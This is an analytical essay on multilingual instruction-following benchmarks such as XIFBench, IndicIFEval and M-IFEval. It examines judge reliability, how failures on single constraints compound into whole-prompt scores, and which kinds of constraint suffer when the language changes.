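The experiment also can't separate the effects of a better translation, a more familiar topic and a more natural style, because a localised prompt may have all three. The results support correcting prompts in Arabic and Yoruba, where a small benefit is likely, but not adding 7 to 22 points to scores from machine-translated tests.

Some published examples also show how hard it is to tell a model's mistake from a fault in the test. One Spanish prompt requires the whole answer to be in double quotation marks. Zeng and colleagues count the answers from Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 as breaking this rule, yet the paper shows both in double quotation marks. If those quotation marks were part of the answers, the checking program scored them incorrectly.

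A Malay prompt asks for a five-day itinerary with three bullet points. The answers printed for Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini 1.5 Flash are both four-line poems about islands, with the same last word. Zeng and colleagues attribute the poems to the models' exposure to Malay literature. It seems more likely that the table pairs the prompt with answers to a different request.

To find such errors, the team had one language model answer the prompts and another classify each failure as a limit of the first model, a fault in the prompt or a fault in the checking program. Human reviewers then examined the flagged cases.

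### Judging every language with English questions

An LLM judge avoids some of these problems because it can recognise "müziği" as a form of "müzik" and find the end of a sentence without a full stop. But it has to apply the same standard in every language, and translating the standard could change it.

XIFBench keeps its yes/no questions in English for this reason. Its judge, GPT-4o, writes brief observations on a response before answering the questions. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o's answers agreed with human ones 94.7% of the time on average. When GPT-4o gave each response a single score from 1 to 10, agreement was 60.9%.

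Li and colleagues revised the paper in November 2025. The new version adds a comparison with translated questions, for which Li and colleagues report an average agreement of 88.5%:

| Method | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 95.9% | 96.7% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| Translated questions | 93.7% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 86.7% | 84.6% | 84.9% |
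| Single score from 1 to 10 | 71.7% | 56.7% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 58.3% | 69.4% |

Agreement is 11 points lower in Hindi and about 8 points lower in Swahili when the questions are translated. It also differs by 2 points in English, where nothing was translated, so some of the drop in the other languages may have another cause. A drop of 6 to 11 points is still good evidence for keeping the questions in English.

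English questions are probably more accurate than a single 1-to-10 score, but by less than the 34-point gap between 94.7% and 60.9%. The 94.7% counts individual questions, while the 60.9% counts whole answers. With about 4.7 questions per prompt, a judge that is right on 94.7% of questions would get every question right in about 77% of answers, if its errors were independent. The scoring rule also treated any answer scoring above 5 as meeting every requirement. An answer that met four requirements out of five might reasonably get 8 out of 10, and GPT-4o would then seem to disagree with the humans.

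The 92% agreement rate in Swahili is weaker evidence than the same rate would be from native speakers who had judged the answers independently. The two annotators saw GPT-4o's verdicts and observations before deciding whether to reverse them, which makes agreement more likely. Li and colleagues also state that their annotators were not native speakers of Russian, Arabic, Hindi or Swahili.

Bad answers can also raise agreement between humans and the judge. Li and colleagues point out that the 1-to-10 score did unexpectedly well in Swahili because two of the three models wrote such poor answers that both humans and the judge failed them. The same could be true of the yes/no questions, since an answer that is in the wrong language or makes no sense is easy to reject. Fluent Swahili answers with one subtle mistake are harder to judge, and these samples probably contained few of them.

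Li and colleagues ran their agreement study because Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had found that LLM judges agree with humans more in some languages than in others. Jayakumar and colleagues cite that study and a 2025 paper by Fu and Liu as evidence that language models are often weaker judges outside English, and they use programs instead. The higher disagreement in MaXIFE's low-resource languages is consistent with this. The agreement rates don't show whether judges' errors make the measured gap between languages too small, as when a judge overlooks mistakes in Swahili, or too large, as when it misreads good Swahili.

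Asking the same English questions about every answer also doesn't correct for a faulty prompt. If the Swahili translation loses a requirement, GPT-4o will still check for it and mark the model down for not meeting it, even though it wasn't in the prompt. To find such cases, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each translation with the English original, with the help of a translation back into English. They report in the text that 0.29% of requirements were inconsistent, but in their table the rate ranges from 0.3% in Chinese to 1.4% in Arabic. With nearly five requirements per prompt, a 1.4% rate could affect about 6% of Arabic prompts. GPT-4o also wrote the constraints and judged the answers, so a mistake in Arabic that it can't recognise could pass every stage.

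### Comparable scores or realistic requests

The simplest way to make a test comparable across languages is to remove whatever doesn't translate. XIFBench, for example, has no word or character limits, so it can restrict an answer's length only by the number of sentences or paragraphs. CL-IFEval leaves out about a third of IFEval's prompts, and IndicIFEval's comparison across 14 languages leaves out about 40%.

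XIFBench systematically leaves out some kinds of requests that people do make, such as 200-word summaries, headlines in capitals and slogans that rhyme, so its scores provide no direct evidence of how well a model handles them. People set word limits in Hindi as well as in English, even if 200 words don't convey exactly the same amount in both. Leaving word limits out makes the comparison between languages fairer but reveals less about what a Hindi speaker can expect from a model. M-IFEval makes the opposite choice for some of its prompts by including rules that exist in only one language and therefore have no English score for comparison.

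IndicIFEval includes both translated prompts and prompts based on native texts, and the two sets can lead to different choices of model. Jayakumar and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on the translated Hindi prompts, but on the native Hindi prompts GPT-5 passed 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 58.9%. A Hindi publisher choosing between the two models would learn more from the native prompts if its requests involve keywords and sentence counts. Only the translated prompts can be used to measure how far either model's Hindi lags behind its English.

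## Whether added constraints hurt more in low-resource languages

Translated prompts can also show whether a model falls further behind in Hindi or Swahili as a prompt gains constraints. Statisticians speak of an interaction when the effect of one factor, here the number of constraints, depends on another, here the language. But someone who says that added constraints "hurt more" in low-resource languages could mean any of these:

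- Models score lower in low-resource languages, however many constraints a prompt has.
- The gap with English, in percentage points, widens as prompts gain constraints.
- A model's success rate on each single constraint falls faster in low-resource languages as other constraints join it.

The benchmarks described so far leave little doubt that scores are lower. A widening gap proves less than it seems to, because compounding alone can produce one. Only a faster fall in the success rate per constraint would mean that models have a special difficulty with combining constraints in Swahili. In this invented example, a model goes from one constraint per prompt to five, and its misses are independent:

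| What happens to the success rate per constraint | English | Swahili | Gap in whole prompts passed, one constraint | Gap in whole prompts passed, five constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level in both languages | 95% → 95% | 85% → 85% | 10.0 points | 33.0 points |
| Falls by 7 points in both | 95% → 88% | 85% → 78% | 10.0 points | 23.9 points |
| Falls only in Swahili | 95% → 95% | 85% → 70% | 10.0 points | 60.6 points |

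The gap widens in every row, but a developer's remedy depends on which row applies. In the first row the model needs better basic Swahili, while in the last it may need practice with long lists of constraints in Swahili.

### XIFBench's design and main results

XIFBench comes closest to testing this, because it adds as many as five constraints to the same tasks in six languages. Li and colleagues grouped requests from three existing test sets into 131 clusters by similarity and picked one from each. They then discarded those that were unclear, too difficult or tied to one language, which left 93.

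One example request asks whether the "five-second rule" exists, the belief that food is safe to eat if it spends less than five seconds on the floor. The constraints that can be added to it fall into five categories. The answer might have to discuss scientific research (content), keep a neutral tone (style), take the perspective of a parent talking to a child (situation), follow a question-and-answer format (format) or use at most two sentences per section (numerical). GPT-4o proposed the constraints and worked them into the wording of the request.

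Each request has six versions, with zero to five added constraints, which makes 558 prompts. Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. Material that the model has to work on, such as a passage to summarise, stayed untranslated, so a Swahili prompt can contain a block of English.

The 93 original requests aren't free of constraints. They contain 2.9 on average, counted as the yes/no questions that the judge answers, and the extended versions contain 5.0. In the results below, the first figure is the percentage of individual constraints met and the second is the percentage of whole prompts passed:

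| Model | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.6 / 76.9 | 92.5 / 73.3 | 92.7 / 74.2 | 90.8 / 69.2 | 92.8 / 73.8 | 90.8 / 65.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.3 / 78.1 | 93.0 / 76.7 | 93.0 / 77.0 | 91.9 / 75.8 | 92.0 / 71.7 | 89.5 / 69.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.1 / 66.1 | 81.3 / 53.0 | 84.6 / 61.6 | 75.9 / 46.1 | 76.1 / 43.5 | 74.5 / 40.1 |
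| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.7 / 70.9 | 83.4 / 48.9 | 87.3 / 58.2 | 76.4 / 40.2 | 80.9 / 42.7 | 73.4 / 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.5 / 67.7 | 89.1 / 63.3 | 89.2 / 64.9 | 85.4 / 57.2 | 82.3 / 51.3 | 40.9 / 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89.7 / 64.7 | 88.5 / 61.1 | 87.8 / 60.6 | 82.1 / 51.4 | 70.0 / 33.9 | 23.5 / 5.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 86.4 / 56.5 | 87.2 / 60.3 | 85.0 / 54.2 | 78.6 / 43.2 | 71.3 / 34.6 | 25.6 / 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 / 58.9 | 79.1 / 42.8 | 79.5 / 44.9 | 63.2 / 25.3 | 66.8 / 27.2 | 38.6 / 9.7 |
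| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 / 59.9 | 87.4 / 57.3 | 83.3 / 52.3 | 77.1 / 41.0 | 59.6 / 21.1 | 10.0 / 1.1 |
| Average | 90.0 / 66.6 | 86.8 / 59.6 | 86.9 / 60.9 | 80.2 / 49.9 | 76.9 / 44.4 | 51.9 / 26.7 |

On average, accuracy is clearly lower in languages with fewer resources. But the models did no better in Chinese, which Li and colleagues class as high-resource, than in Russian, which they class as medium. Both Llama models did better in Hindi (low) than in Arabic (medium). The Swahili average combines very different results. Losses on individual constraints compared with English ranged from 3 points for GPT-4o to 78 for Qwen2.5 7B. The judge was an earlier version of GPT-4o, which may have favoured the version being tested.

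In the paper's table, no model meets more than 80% of individual constraints in Hindi while passing fewer than 40% of prompts, although the text says several do. The four models that meet more than 80% of the constraints pass between 42.7% and 73.8% of Hindi prompts, and the four that pass fewer than 40% of prompts meet at most 71.3% of the constraints.

Li and colleagues also observe that the gap between the two scores is largest in low-resource languages, and they interpret this as difficulty with following a whole instruction. Arithmetic explains most of this pattern. If each prompt has 4.66 constraints, the average for the full test, and a model misses each one independently, the gap is about 24 points for a model that meets 92% of constraints. It peaks at about 52 points for a model that meets 66% and shrinks below that, because a model that meets hardly any constraints scores close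 to zero on both measures. Qwen2.5 7B follows this curve, with a gap of 28 points in English, 39 in Hindi and only 9 in Swahili, by far its worst language.

### Checking the scores against compounding

The same arithmetic gives a prediction for every model and language. If a model meets a share p of individual constraints, compounding predicts that it passes about p⁴·⁶⁶ of the prompts. Li and colleagues did not publish these predictions, which come from applying the formula to the averages in their table:

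| Model | Language | Individual constraints met | Whole prompts, predicted | Whole prompts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | English | 91.7% | 66.8% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Hindi | 80.9% | 37.2% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Swahili | 73.4% | 23.7% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | English | 90.5% | 62.8% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Hindi | 82.3% | 40.3% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Swahili | 40.9% | 1.6% | 10.4% |

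Llama 3.1 70B scores 11 points lower in Hindi than in English on individual constraints and 28 points lower on whole prompts, which require every constraint to be met. Compounding the errors on individual constraints predicts a whole-prompt gap of about 30 points, so it accounts for the full gap without any extra difficulty in combining constraints in Hindi. The observed gap is smaller than predicted for seven of the nine models. It is larger for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 0.2 and 1.8 points, which is well within chance on 558 prompts.

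The result depends on using the right number of constraints. The paper lists 1,664 for its 558 prompts, or 3.0 each, and with that figure the predictions for Llama would be too high instead of too low. But that total seems to be a mistake, because its count for the extended prompts, 1,395, is exactly the number of constraints the researchers added (93 × 15) and leaves out those already in the requests. The paper's averages per prompt imply a total of about 2,600, and they match its description of the distribution, which peaks at five for the extended prompts.

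In all 54 combinations of model and language, models passed more prompts than the formula predicts, partly because prompts differ in their number of constraints. Prompts with only one or two constraints raise the pass rate by more than equally unusual prompts with many constraints lower it, especially when p is low. If the number of constraints has a roughly bell-shaped distribution with the paper's standard deviations, the predictions for Llama rise to about 68% in English and 40% in Hindi. This 28-point gap matches the observed one. For Qwen2.5 72B in Swahili, the prediction rises to between 4% and 5%, still less than half of the observed 10.4%.

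The rest of that excess suggests that missed constraints cluster in certain answers. For example, about 40% of Qwen's Swahili answers might meet no constraints while the others meet 69% of theirs. That would fit both of its Swahili scores, as would many other patterns. A model that often misunderstands Swahili, or drifts into another language, might produce something like this.

Wrong-language answers can be common. In *Index-Translate*, a report on a family of translation models, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave them on 2,793 constrained translation tasks into low-resource languages. The rate was 73.5% for Qwen3.5 2B, 18.5% for Qwen3.5 9B and 7.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Those tasks require the model to translate, often from Chinese, so the rates don't apply to ordinary Swahili prompts. But they show that a small model can answer in the wrong language far more often than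 a large one, which makes whole-prompt scores in low-resource languages hard to compare between models.

This check addresses the widening gap but not the success rate per constraint at each level, because the averages pool prompts with anywhere from zero to five added constraints. Llama's 80.9% average in Hindi could reflect the same rate at every level, or a fall from about 90% with no added constraints to about 75% with five, which would be a real loss of skill.

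### Two versions of the complexity result

Li and colleagues plotted whole-prompt accuracy for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5 72B and GLM-4 9B with zero to five added constraints. Gemini's accuracy declined gently in every language. Accuracy for the other two models declined more steeply, and with five added constraints it fell to levels in Swahili that Li and colleagues call unacceptable. In the March 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that medium- and low-resource languages show "slightly sharper degradation" than English and Chinese.

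According to a third-party summary, Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their November 2025 version, which NeurIPS accepted. The summary says that accuracy falls roughly linearly as constraints are added, and that the rate of decline has no clear link to resource level. That version's abstract lists complexity among the influences on multilingual instruction following but doesn't give the direction of its effect. If the summary is accurate, the researchers dropped their only claim that constraints and resource level interact, and the more cautious reading deserves more weight.

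Both descriptions could fit the same data, because whole-prompt scores can fall at different speeds without any change in skill. Suppose that models met 90% of individual constraints in English, 77% in Hindi and 52% in Swahili, close to the averages for the nine models, and that these rates never changed. Going from three constraints to six, roughly the range in XIFBench, would have this effect:

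| Language | Pass rate, three constraints | Pass rate, six constraints | Fall in points | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 53% | 20 | 27% |
| Hindi | 46% | 21% | 25 | 54% |
| Swahili | 14% | 2% | 12 | 86% |

Accuracy measured in points falls fastest in Hindi and slowest in Swahili as constraints are added, so the decline has no clear link to resource level. As a share of the starting score, however, the decline grows steadily from English to Swahili. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither is evidence that constraints are harder to combine in Swahili.

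The samples are also small for detecting a subtle difference. Each point on a curve rests on 93 prompts, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. An interaction compares two differences, so it involves four such scores. If the four were independent, the margin would double to about 20 points. It is probably smaller in XIFBench because every language has the same prompts, but a "slightly sharper" difference is still hard to judge by eye from three models.

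Even a large and consistent difference might come from the kinds of constraints added rather than their number. The original requests mostly constrain content, while the added constraints are spread evenly over the five categories, so longer prompts also have a different mix. Li and colleagues found that accuracy in low-resource languages dropped most for constraints on style and situation. A model's accuracy could therefore fall faster in Swahili because the model handles the added kinds of constraints badly in that language, even when each appears alone.

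Some of this can be checked without a new test. Li and colleagues' code and data are public, and the judge assesses each constraint separately, so anyone who reruns the models could calculate the share of constraints met at each level in each language, broken down by category.

### Translation instructions in seven languages

*IFMTBench*, which Sun, Zheng and colleagues at Tencent published in May 2026, compares single and combined constraints for newer models. Each task is a translation with added constraints, such as using given glossary terms, keeping a JSON structure intact or writing formally. The researchers hold the source text and target language fixed and change only the language of the instruction, so the same Japanese-to-French task might come with instructions in English or Korean. The test therefore measures how well a model understands constraints stated in each language, not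 how well it writes in that language under constraints.

There are 4,506 items with one constraint and 2,838 with two or three. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows the lowest and highest over the seven instruction languages, with the spread between them as a percentage of the model's average:

| Model | One constraint | Relative spread | Combined constraints | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
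| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.36–0.47 | 26.9% | 0.05–0.09 | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.52–0.59 | about 13% | 0.20–0.30 | about 40% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.81–0.85 | about 5% | 0.77–0.80 | about 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.90–0.93 | 3.3% | 0.84–0.85 | 1.2% |

For the smallest model, the relative spread doubles although the absolute spread shrinks from 11 points to 4. The scoring rule accounts for much of this. Glossary terms and data structures are scored pass or fail, and style and use of context earn partial credit. The pass-or-fail results are multiplied together and then by the average of the partial scores, so failing a single pass-or-fail constraint reduces the score for the whole item to zero.

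If a model meets each constraint independently, its chance of meeting all of them is the product of the individual success rates, so adding constraints can increase the ratio between its scores in two languages. Suppose a model meets each of two pass-or-fail constraints 60% of the time in English and 50% in Korean. With one constraint, the English score is 1.2 times the Korean one. With both, the scores are 36% and 25%, and the ratio is 1.44. For a model with success rates of 98% and 96%, the ratio only rises from 1.02 to 1.04. The relative gap between languages can therefore grow substantially for weak models but barely change for strong ones, even if combining constraints is equally hard in both languages.

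Gemini's spread across languages shrank slightly, which multiplication doesn't predict. According to the paper, Gemini followed glossary, style and context constraints almost as well in combination as alone. Its score fell mainly on data structures, from above 0.94 to 0.72. The language of the request may have little effect on whether a model breaks a JSON file, in which case the losses would be about the same in all seven languages. A change of 0.02 in a spread this small could also be due to chance.

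Qwen3.5 2B's spread grew in points as well, from 7 to 10. Compounding can also cause this when scores are in the middle of the range. But the single and combined items contain different constraints, so any comparison between them is rough. Every combined item includes a glossary, one of the hardest requirements, while the single items include easy ones such as leaving code untranslated. The researchers also made the individual constraints milder in combined items because they couldn't otherwise write coherent texts that satisfied them all. If small models have particular trouble with a glossary when the instruction is in Korean, that alone would widen the spread on combined items.

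All seven languages tested (Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish) have plenty of data, and the paper lists Arabic and Hindi among the languages it doesn't cover. Its results support the view that weaker models are less consistent across languages, but they can't show whether added constraints hurt more in a low-resource language such as Swahili.

### Multi-IF and constraints added by turn

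Multi-IF was an earlier attempt to increase both the number of constraints and languages. In 2024, He and colleagues tested 14 models on its 4,501 three-turn conversations, and every model failed more often with each additional turn. According to the abstract, error rates were also generally higher in languages with non-Latin scripts (Hindi, Russian and Chinese).

The findings about turns and languages are separate, and together they don't establish that accuracy falls faster from the first turn to the third in Hindi than in other languages. Russian and Chinese also have far more data than Hindi, so grouping the languages by script is not the same as grouping them by resource level.

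Using multiple turns adds another complication, because by the third turn the model has more constraints to meet, a longer conversation to read and its own earlier answers, including any mistakes, to work from. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on conversations with language models, describes a test called MT-Eval in which errors accumulated over successive exchanges and models did worse when the relevant information was further back. Harada and colleagues also added constraints turn by turn in a variant of their own test, and accuracy fell much as it did when they gave all the constraints at once. The similar decline suggests that the number of constraints causes a good part of it.

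The results of ComplexIF, a test by Xu and colleagues, point the same way, since conversation length had no detectable effect. But in ComplexIF the model writes only the last answer, so its own earlier mistakes can't affect that answer. In Multi-IF, such mistakes could accumulate faster in Hindi than in English, and a comparison by turn would make this look like difficulty with the number of constraints.

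### A design that could settle the question

The most direct approach is to give a model the same constraints separately and together, in both languages. For the street-party notice, three English prompts would each include one constraint: three bullet points, the word "music" twice, or no commas. A fourth would include all three. The Swahili prompts would match them, with "muziki" as the keyword. Researchers would then compare how often the model meets each constraint alone with how often it meets the same constraint alongside the other two.

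This comparison avoids two of the problems above. Compounding doesn't affect it, because it never uses the whole-prompt score, and the mix of constraints stays the same, because every constraint in the long prompt also appears in a short one. If the Swahili keyword is rarer or harder to fit into a sentence, that affects both Swahili scores and mostly cancels out.

A logistic regression could then combine the results for many tasks. For each individual constraint in a prompt with k constraints, the model would be:

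log-odds(met) = task + constraint + a·L + b·(k − 1) + c·L·(k − 1)

L is 1 for Swahili, the low-resource language, and 0 for English. The first two terms allow some tasks and constraints to be harder than others. The coefficient a is the gap between the two languages with a single constraint, b is the effect of each additional constraint in English, and c is the interaction between language and the number of constraints. A clearly negative c would mean that each additional constraint reduces the odds of success by a larger factor in Swahili than in English.

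Researchers should also report the result in percentage points, because Swahili can lose more points than English even when c is positive. A result that holds on both scales would be much more convincing than one that holds on only one. Researchers could also name their main scale in advance to avoid suspicion that they chose it after seeing the results.

Detecting whether added constraints hurt more in low-resource languages would require a large test. If adding constraints lowered the success rate from 90% to 85% in English and from 80% to 70% in Swahili, researchers would need about 1,840 independent checks of individual constraints in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference between the two drops at the usual 5% significance level. Four hundred tasks with five constraints each would supply 2,000 checks and require 2,400 prompts per language.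 Constraints within the same answer aren't fully independent, which raises the number of checks needed, but using the same tasks in every condition lowers it.

Ceiling and floor effects need attention before the main run. GPT-4o met 93.6% of XIFBench's constraints in English, and it may score so close to 100% on single constraints that an easy English test would not measure its full ability. Qwen2.5 7B met 10% in Swahili, so added constraints could barely lower its score. A pilot could identify constraints that a model meets perhaps 30% to 90% of the time in both languages. Researchers could also repeat the analysis without the models near the ceiling, as Enevoldsen and colleagues did in mathematics.

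Evaluations should count answers in the wrong language separately at every k. If these answers become more frequent as Swahili prompts get longer, then added constraints do hurt more in Swahili, but because the model stops answering in Swahili rather than because it has trouble meeting several requirements at once. Running the regression with and without those answers would distinguish the two explanations.

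Testing a single low-resource language, even with many prompts, can't show whether added constraints hurt accuracy more in low-resource languages generally, because scores can differ widely between these languages. XIFBench includes two, Hindi and Swahili, and Qwen2.5 72B met 82.3% of constraints in Hindi and 40.9% in Swahili. A larger effect of added constraints in Swahili might therefore not hold for other low-resource languages. A general conclusion would require the same pattern in perhaps a dozen of them, with different scripts and from different families.

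## Which kinds of constraint are lost when the language changes

Adding constraints to a Swahili prompt usually changes the kinds of constraint it contains as well as the number, and some kinds require far more Swahili than others. A model can set out a notice under headings in much the same way in any language. To make the notice sound like a retired sea captain, it needs a good command of Swahili. Most constraints in the published tests belong to one of five types:

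| Type | Example for the street-party notice | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "Put the programme in a table." | Copy a layout |
| Counting and length | "Write exactly five sentences." | Keep a running total while writing |
| Keywords | "Use the word 'music'" or "Don't mention beer." | Produce an exact word form, or avoid one |
| Style and role | "Write as a retired sea captain." | Choose a register and keep to it |
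| Language of the answer | "Reply in Swahili", in an English prompt | Switch language and not drift back |

The types overlap. "Exactly three bullet points" prescribes both a layout and a number, and researchers file it under different labels.

A constraint type is robust to a change of language if accuracy stays close to the English level, even if that level is low. Dussolle and colleagues found that models produced valid JSON only 67.5% of the time, averaged over English, French, Japanese and Spanish. JSON is therefore a hard constraint, but we can't tell from this average whether it is harder in Japanese than in English.

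### Format and style

XIFBench offers the most direct comparison between layout and tone. Li and colleagues broke down the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5 72B and GLM-4 9B by constraint type, using only the 465 prompts with added constraints. Gemini did about equally well on every type in all six languages. The other two models did worse as resource level fell. Their accuracy dropped most on style and situation constraints (situation includes playing a role), moderately on content, and least on format and numerical constraints. The paper presents these results as radar charts without numerical values, so the order of the types is clearer than the size of the differences.

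The order makes sense, because style depends on vocabulary and grammar that differ between languages. Hindi, for example, has three words for "you", ranging from intimate to respectful, so a writer has to choose a tone when addressing someone. A question-and-answer layout, by contrast, looks the same in Hindi as in English.

But an answer can also pass a format check while getting very little right. A model that replies to a Swahili prompt in garbled Swahili may still use the right headings, though it will probably fail a requirement about tone. Vasileva found an extreme case in English, where 82.4% of the answers that met a requirement to include code blocks did so with empty ones.

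Using GPT-4o as the judge adds further uncertainty, because it can recognise a heading without understanding the Swahili text below it but needs good Swahili to assess tone. Li and colleagues report how often GPT-4o agreed with human annotators in each language, but not for each type of constraint.

Jayakumar and colleagues also found that models follow format constraints well in Indic languages, but the advantage over other constraints is smaller when they compare Hindi with English. The gap between the two languages is similar for format, length, keywords and language of the answer, at 11 to 16 points, excluding prompts that require an English answer with particular capital letters.

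Their keyword group is also much broader than its name suggests. It includes titles, postscripts, section headings, quotation marks and the ban on commas, which other researchers would call format or punctuation. The group makes up 436 of the 834 constraints in the original IFEval, based on figures from Dussolle and colleagues. Only 130 of the 436 require, forbid or count a particular word, so the gap for the whole group reveals little about keywords.

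Zeng and colleagues compare Arabic with Chinese by type, and in their results format does depend on the language:

| Constraint group | Arabic compared with Chinese |
|---|---|
| Punctuation | Within 3 points for the best models |
| Language of the answer | 94% in Arabic, 91% in Chinese |
| Format | 82% in Arabic, 89% in Chinese |
| Capital letters | 12 to 15 points lower in Arabic for every model |
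| Repeating the prompt or giving two answers | 19 points apart |
| Closing phrase or enclosing quotation marks | 28 points apart for Qwen2 7B |

Zeng and colleagues attribute much of this to the two scripts. That can't explain the capital-letter results, because neither Arabic nor Chinese has capital letters. More likely, the team adapted the rule differently in the two languages, or one version made it less clear that models should answer in English. The 28-point difference comes from one small model, and stronger models showed much smaller differences between the two languages on some other groups.

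### Including a word and avoiding one

Jayakumar and colleagues found that, in Indic languages, every model family they tested was much better at avoiding a keyword than at including one. This is the sharpest contrast within a single constraint type. A model can avoid a word by using any synonym or leaving out the idea, but to include it, the model has to write a sentence that uses one exact form.

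In English, the 15 models Vasileva tested included required words 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and avoided a forbidden word equally often. Across the four languages Dussolle and colleagues tested, models did slightly better at including required words (89.6%) than at avoiding forbidden ones (84.1%). The difficulty with required words in Indic languages therefore comes from the models' command of those languages, the checking programs, or both, rather than from a general weakness of language models.

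*IFMTBench* offers some evidence on the checking programs. When a text search fails to find a required glossary term, an LLM judge looks for a legitimate plural or case ending. Even with this second check, the 15 models' scores varied more on the glossary than on any other single constraint, with 71 points between the best and the worst. So weak models struggle to produce a prescribed word even when the test accepts its inflected forms. All seven languages in that test have plenty of data, so the result doesn't show how much of the Indic difficulty would remain with such a check.

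### Constraints that exist in only one language

Translated tests leave out rules that make no sense in English. To include such rules in M-IFEval, Dussolle and colleagues had three team members, native speakers of French, Japanese and Spanish, adapt IFEval to their languages. Each removed the constraints that didn't suit their language, such as word counts and capital letters in Japanese. They then added new constraints meant to be easy for native speakers to follow, and wrote new prompts with one to three constraints each.

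The result was 235 prompts in French, 172 in Japanese and 115 in Spanish. Eight models from around 2024 answered them, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the constraints specific to each language, they averaged 82% in French, 62% in Spanish and 57% in Japanese. Those averages combine some of the easiest and hardest constraints in the test:

| Constraint | Language | Met by the eight models |
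|---|---|---|
| Use the letter ñ a set number of times | Spanish | 0.0% |
| Avoid katakana | Japanese | 14.3% |
| Show the pronunciation after every kanji | Japanese | 14.6% |
| Use the letter ü a set number of times | Spanish | 15.6% |
| Avoid hiragana | Japanese | 35.7% |
| Avoid œ or ç | French | 60.2% |
| Avoid accents | French | 63.8% |
| Speak to the reader informally | French | 90.9% |
| Write all numbers in kanji | Japanese | 91.1% |
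| Avoid the Japanese full stop | Japanese | 92.9% |
| Add the missing accents to a text | French | 98.2% |
| Include a question with Spanish punctuation | Spanish | 100.0% |

The low scores come from rules about individual characters that conflict with normal spelling, not from constraints being specific to one language. For example, Japanese writers use katakana mainly for words borrowed from other languages, including "party" (パーティー). To write a street-party notice without katakana, a model has to use another word for the event itself and avoid any other borrowed words normally written in katakana.

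The models avoided hiragana more often than katakana, even though hiragana is harder to do without because Japanese uses it for most grammatical endings. One possible reason is that a model can avoid hiragana by writing the entire answer in katakana, whereas avoiding katakana requires handling each borrowed word separately.

A French example shows the same conflict with spelling. GPT-4o had to name the hormone that declines during the menopause without using the letter œ. It replied "œstrogène", which is correct but breaks the rule. Spelling the word "oestrogène" would have satisfied both requirements.

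Dussolle and colleagues contrast the score of zero for ñ with high scores on similar English tasks, such as using the letter c at least 60 times. But the Spanish constraint requires an exact number, so one ñ too many is a failure, while the English one sets only a minimum. Exactness can't explain every failure, though, because o1 wrote only two words with ñ when asked for nine in a text about mobile phones.

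Some of these scores also rest on very few prompts. The ñ constraint appears in four prompts and the katakana ban in seven, which gives 32 and 56 answers across the eight models. Eight of the 56 answers avoided katakana, which is enough to show that these models had a serious problem with the ban, but seven prompts per model are too few to rank them on it.

### Answering in the requested language

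IFEval includes prompts that specify the language of the answer, and Zeng and colleagues report the success rate over their 30 languages. The table sets it beside each model's average over all constraints:

| Model | Answers in the requested language | Average over all constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 95.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.8% | 63.1% |
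| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4% | 75.1% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75.6% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 38.6% |

Switching language is partly a separate skill. Llama 3.3 70B beats Gemma 2 9B by 12 points overall but trails it by 9 on this constraint. The larger of Cohere's multilingual Aya models slightly outscores GPT-4o. Zeng and colleagues say that Aya Expanse beats proprietary models at any size, but the 8-billion-parameter version trails every model they list as proprietary by at least 15 points.

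An answer can be in the requested language and still be poor. One prompt, written in Chinese, is for a joke told only in Swahili that includes the words "Thursday" and "merge". GPT-4o told the joke in Chinese and failed. Aya Expanse 32B passed with a sentence that makes little sense, contains no recognisable joke and leaves out "Alhamisi", the Swahili for Thursday. The prompt is also awkward, because it gives both words in Chinese but allows only Swahili in the answer.

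The need to switch languages also contributes to IndicIFEval's 28-point gap between English and Hindi prompts that require an English answer with capital letters. Suppose a model writes capitals correctly in 90% of its English answers, but answers Hindi prompts in English only 80% of the time. It would pass 90% of the English prompts and 72% of the Hindi ones, an 18-point gap even though its skill at capitals is the same.

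Models differ widely on these prompts. Across the Indic languages, Jayakumar and colleagues found gaps of more than 50 points for the Llama and Aya families but only 8 for Google's Gemma 3. Gemma scored 11 points higher with Indic prompts than with English ones when the task was to answer in another specified language. One sentence in the paper assigns this figure to the English-answer group, but the paper's explanation fits only the general answer-language constraint. When the prompt was in English, Gemma often added translations or transliterations in brackets to help the reader, which broke the constraint. These additions lowered its score on English prompts, so the 11-point difference does not reflect unusually good Hindi.

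### The same types in longer lists of constraints

The order of difficulty among constraint types is different when constraints are added than when the language changes. For each constraint added to the prompt, Vasileva found that "structural" constraints lost an average of 7.3% of their starting accuracy and "lexical" ones 3.6%, a ratio of 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.3). *IFMTBench* also reports its largest loss in "structure". Accuracy on format constraints holds up when the language changes, and these results suggest, but do not establish, that it falls as constraints accumulate.

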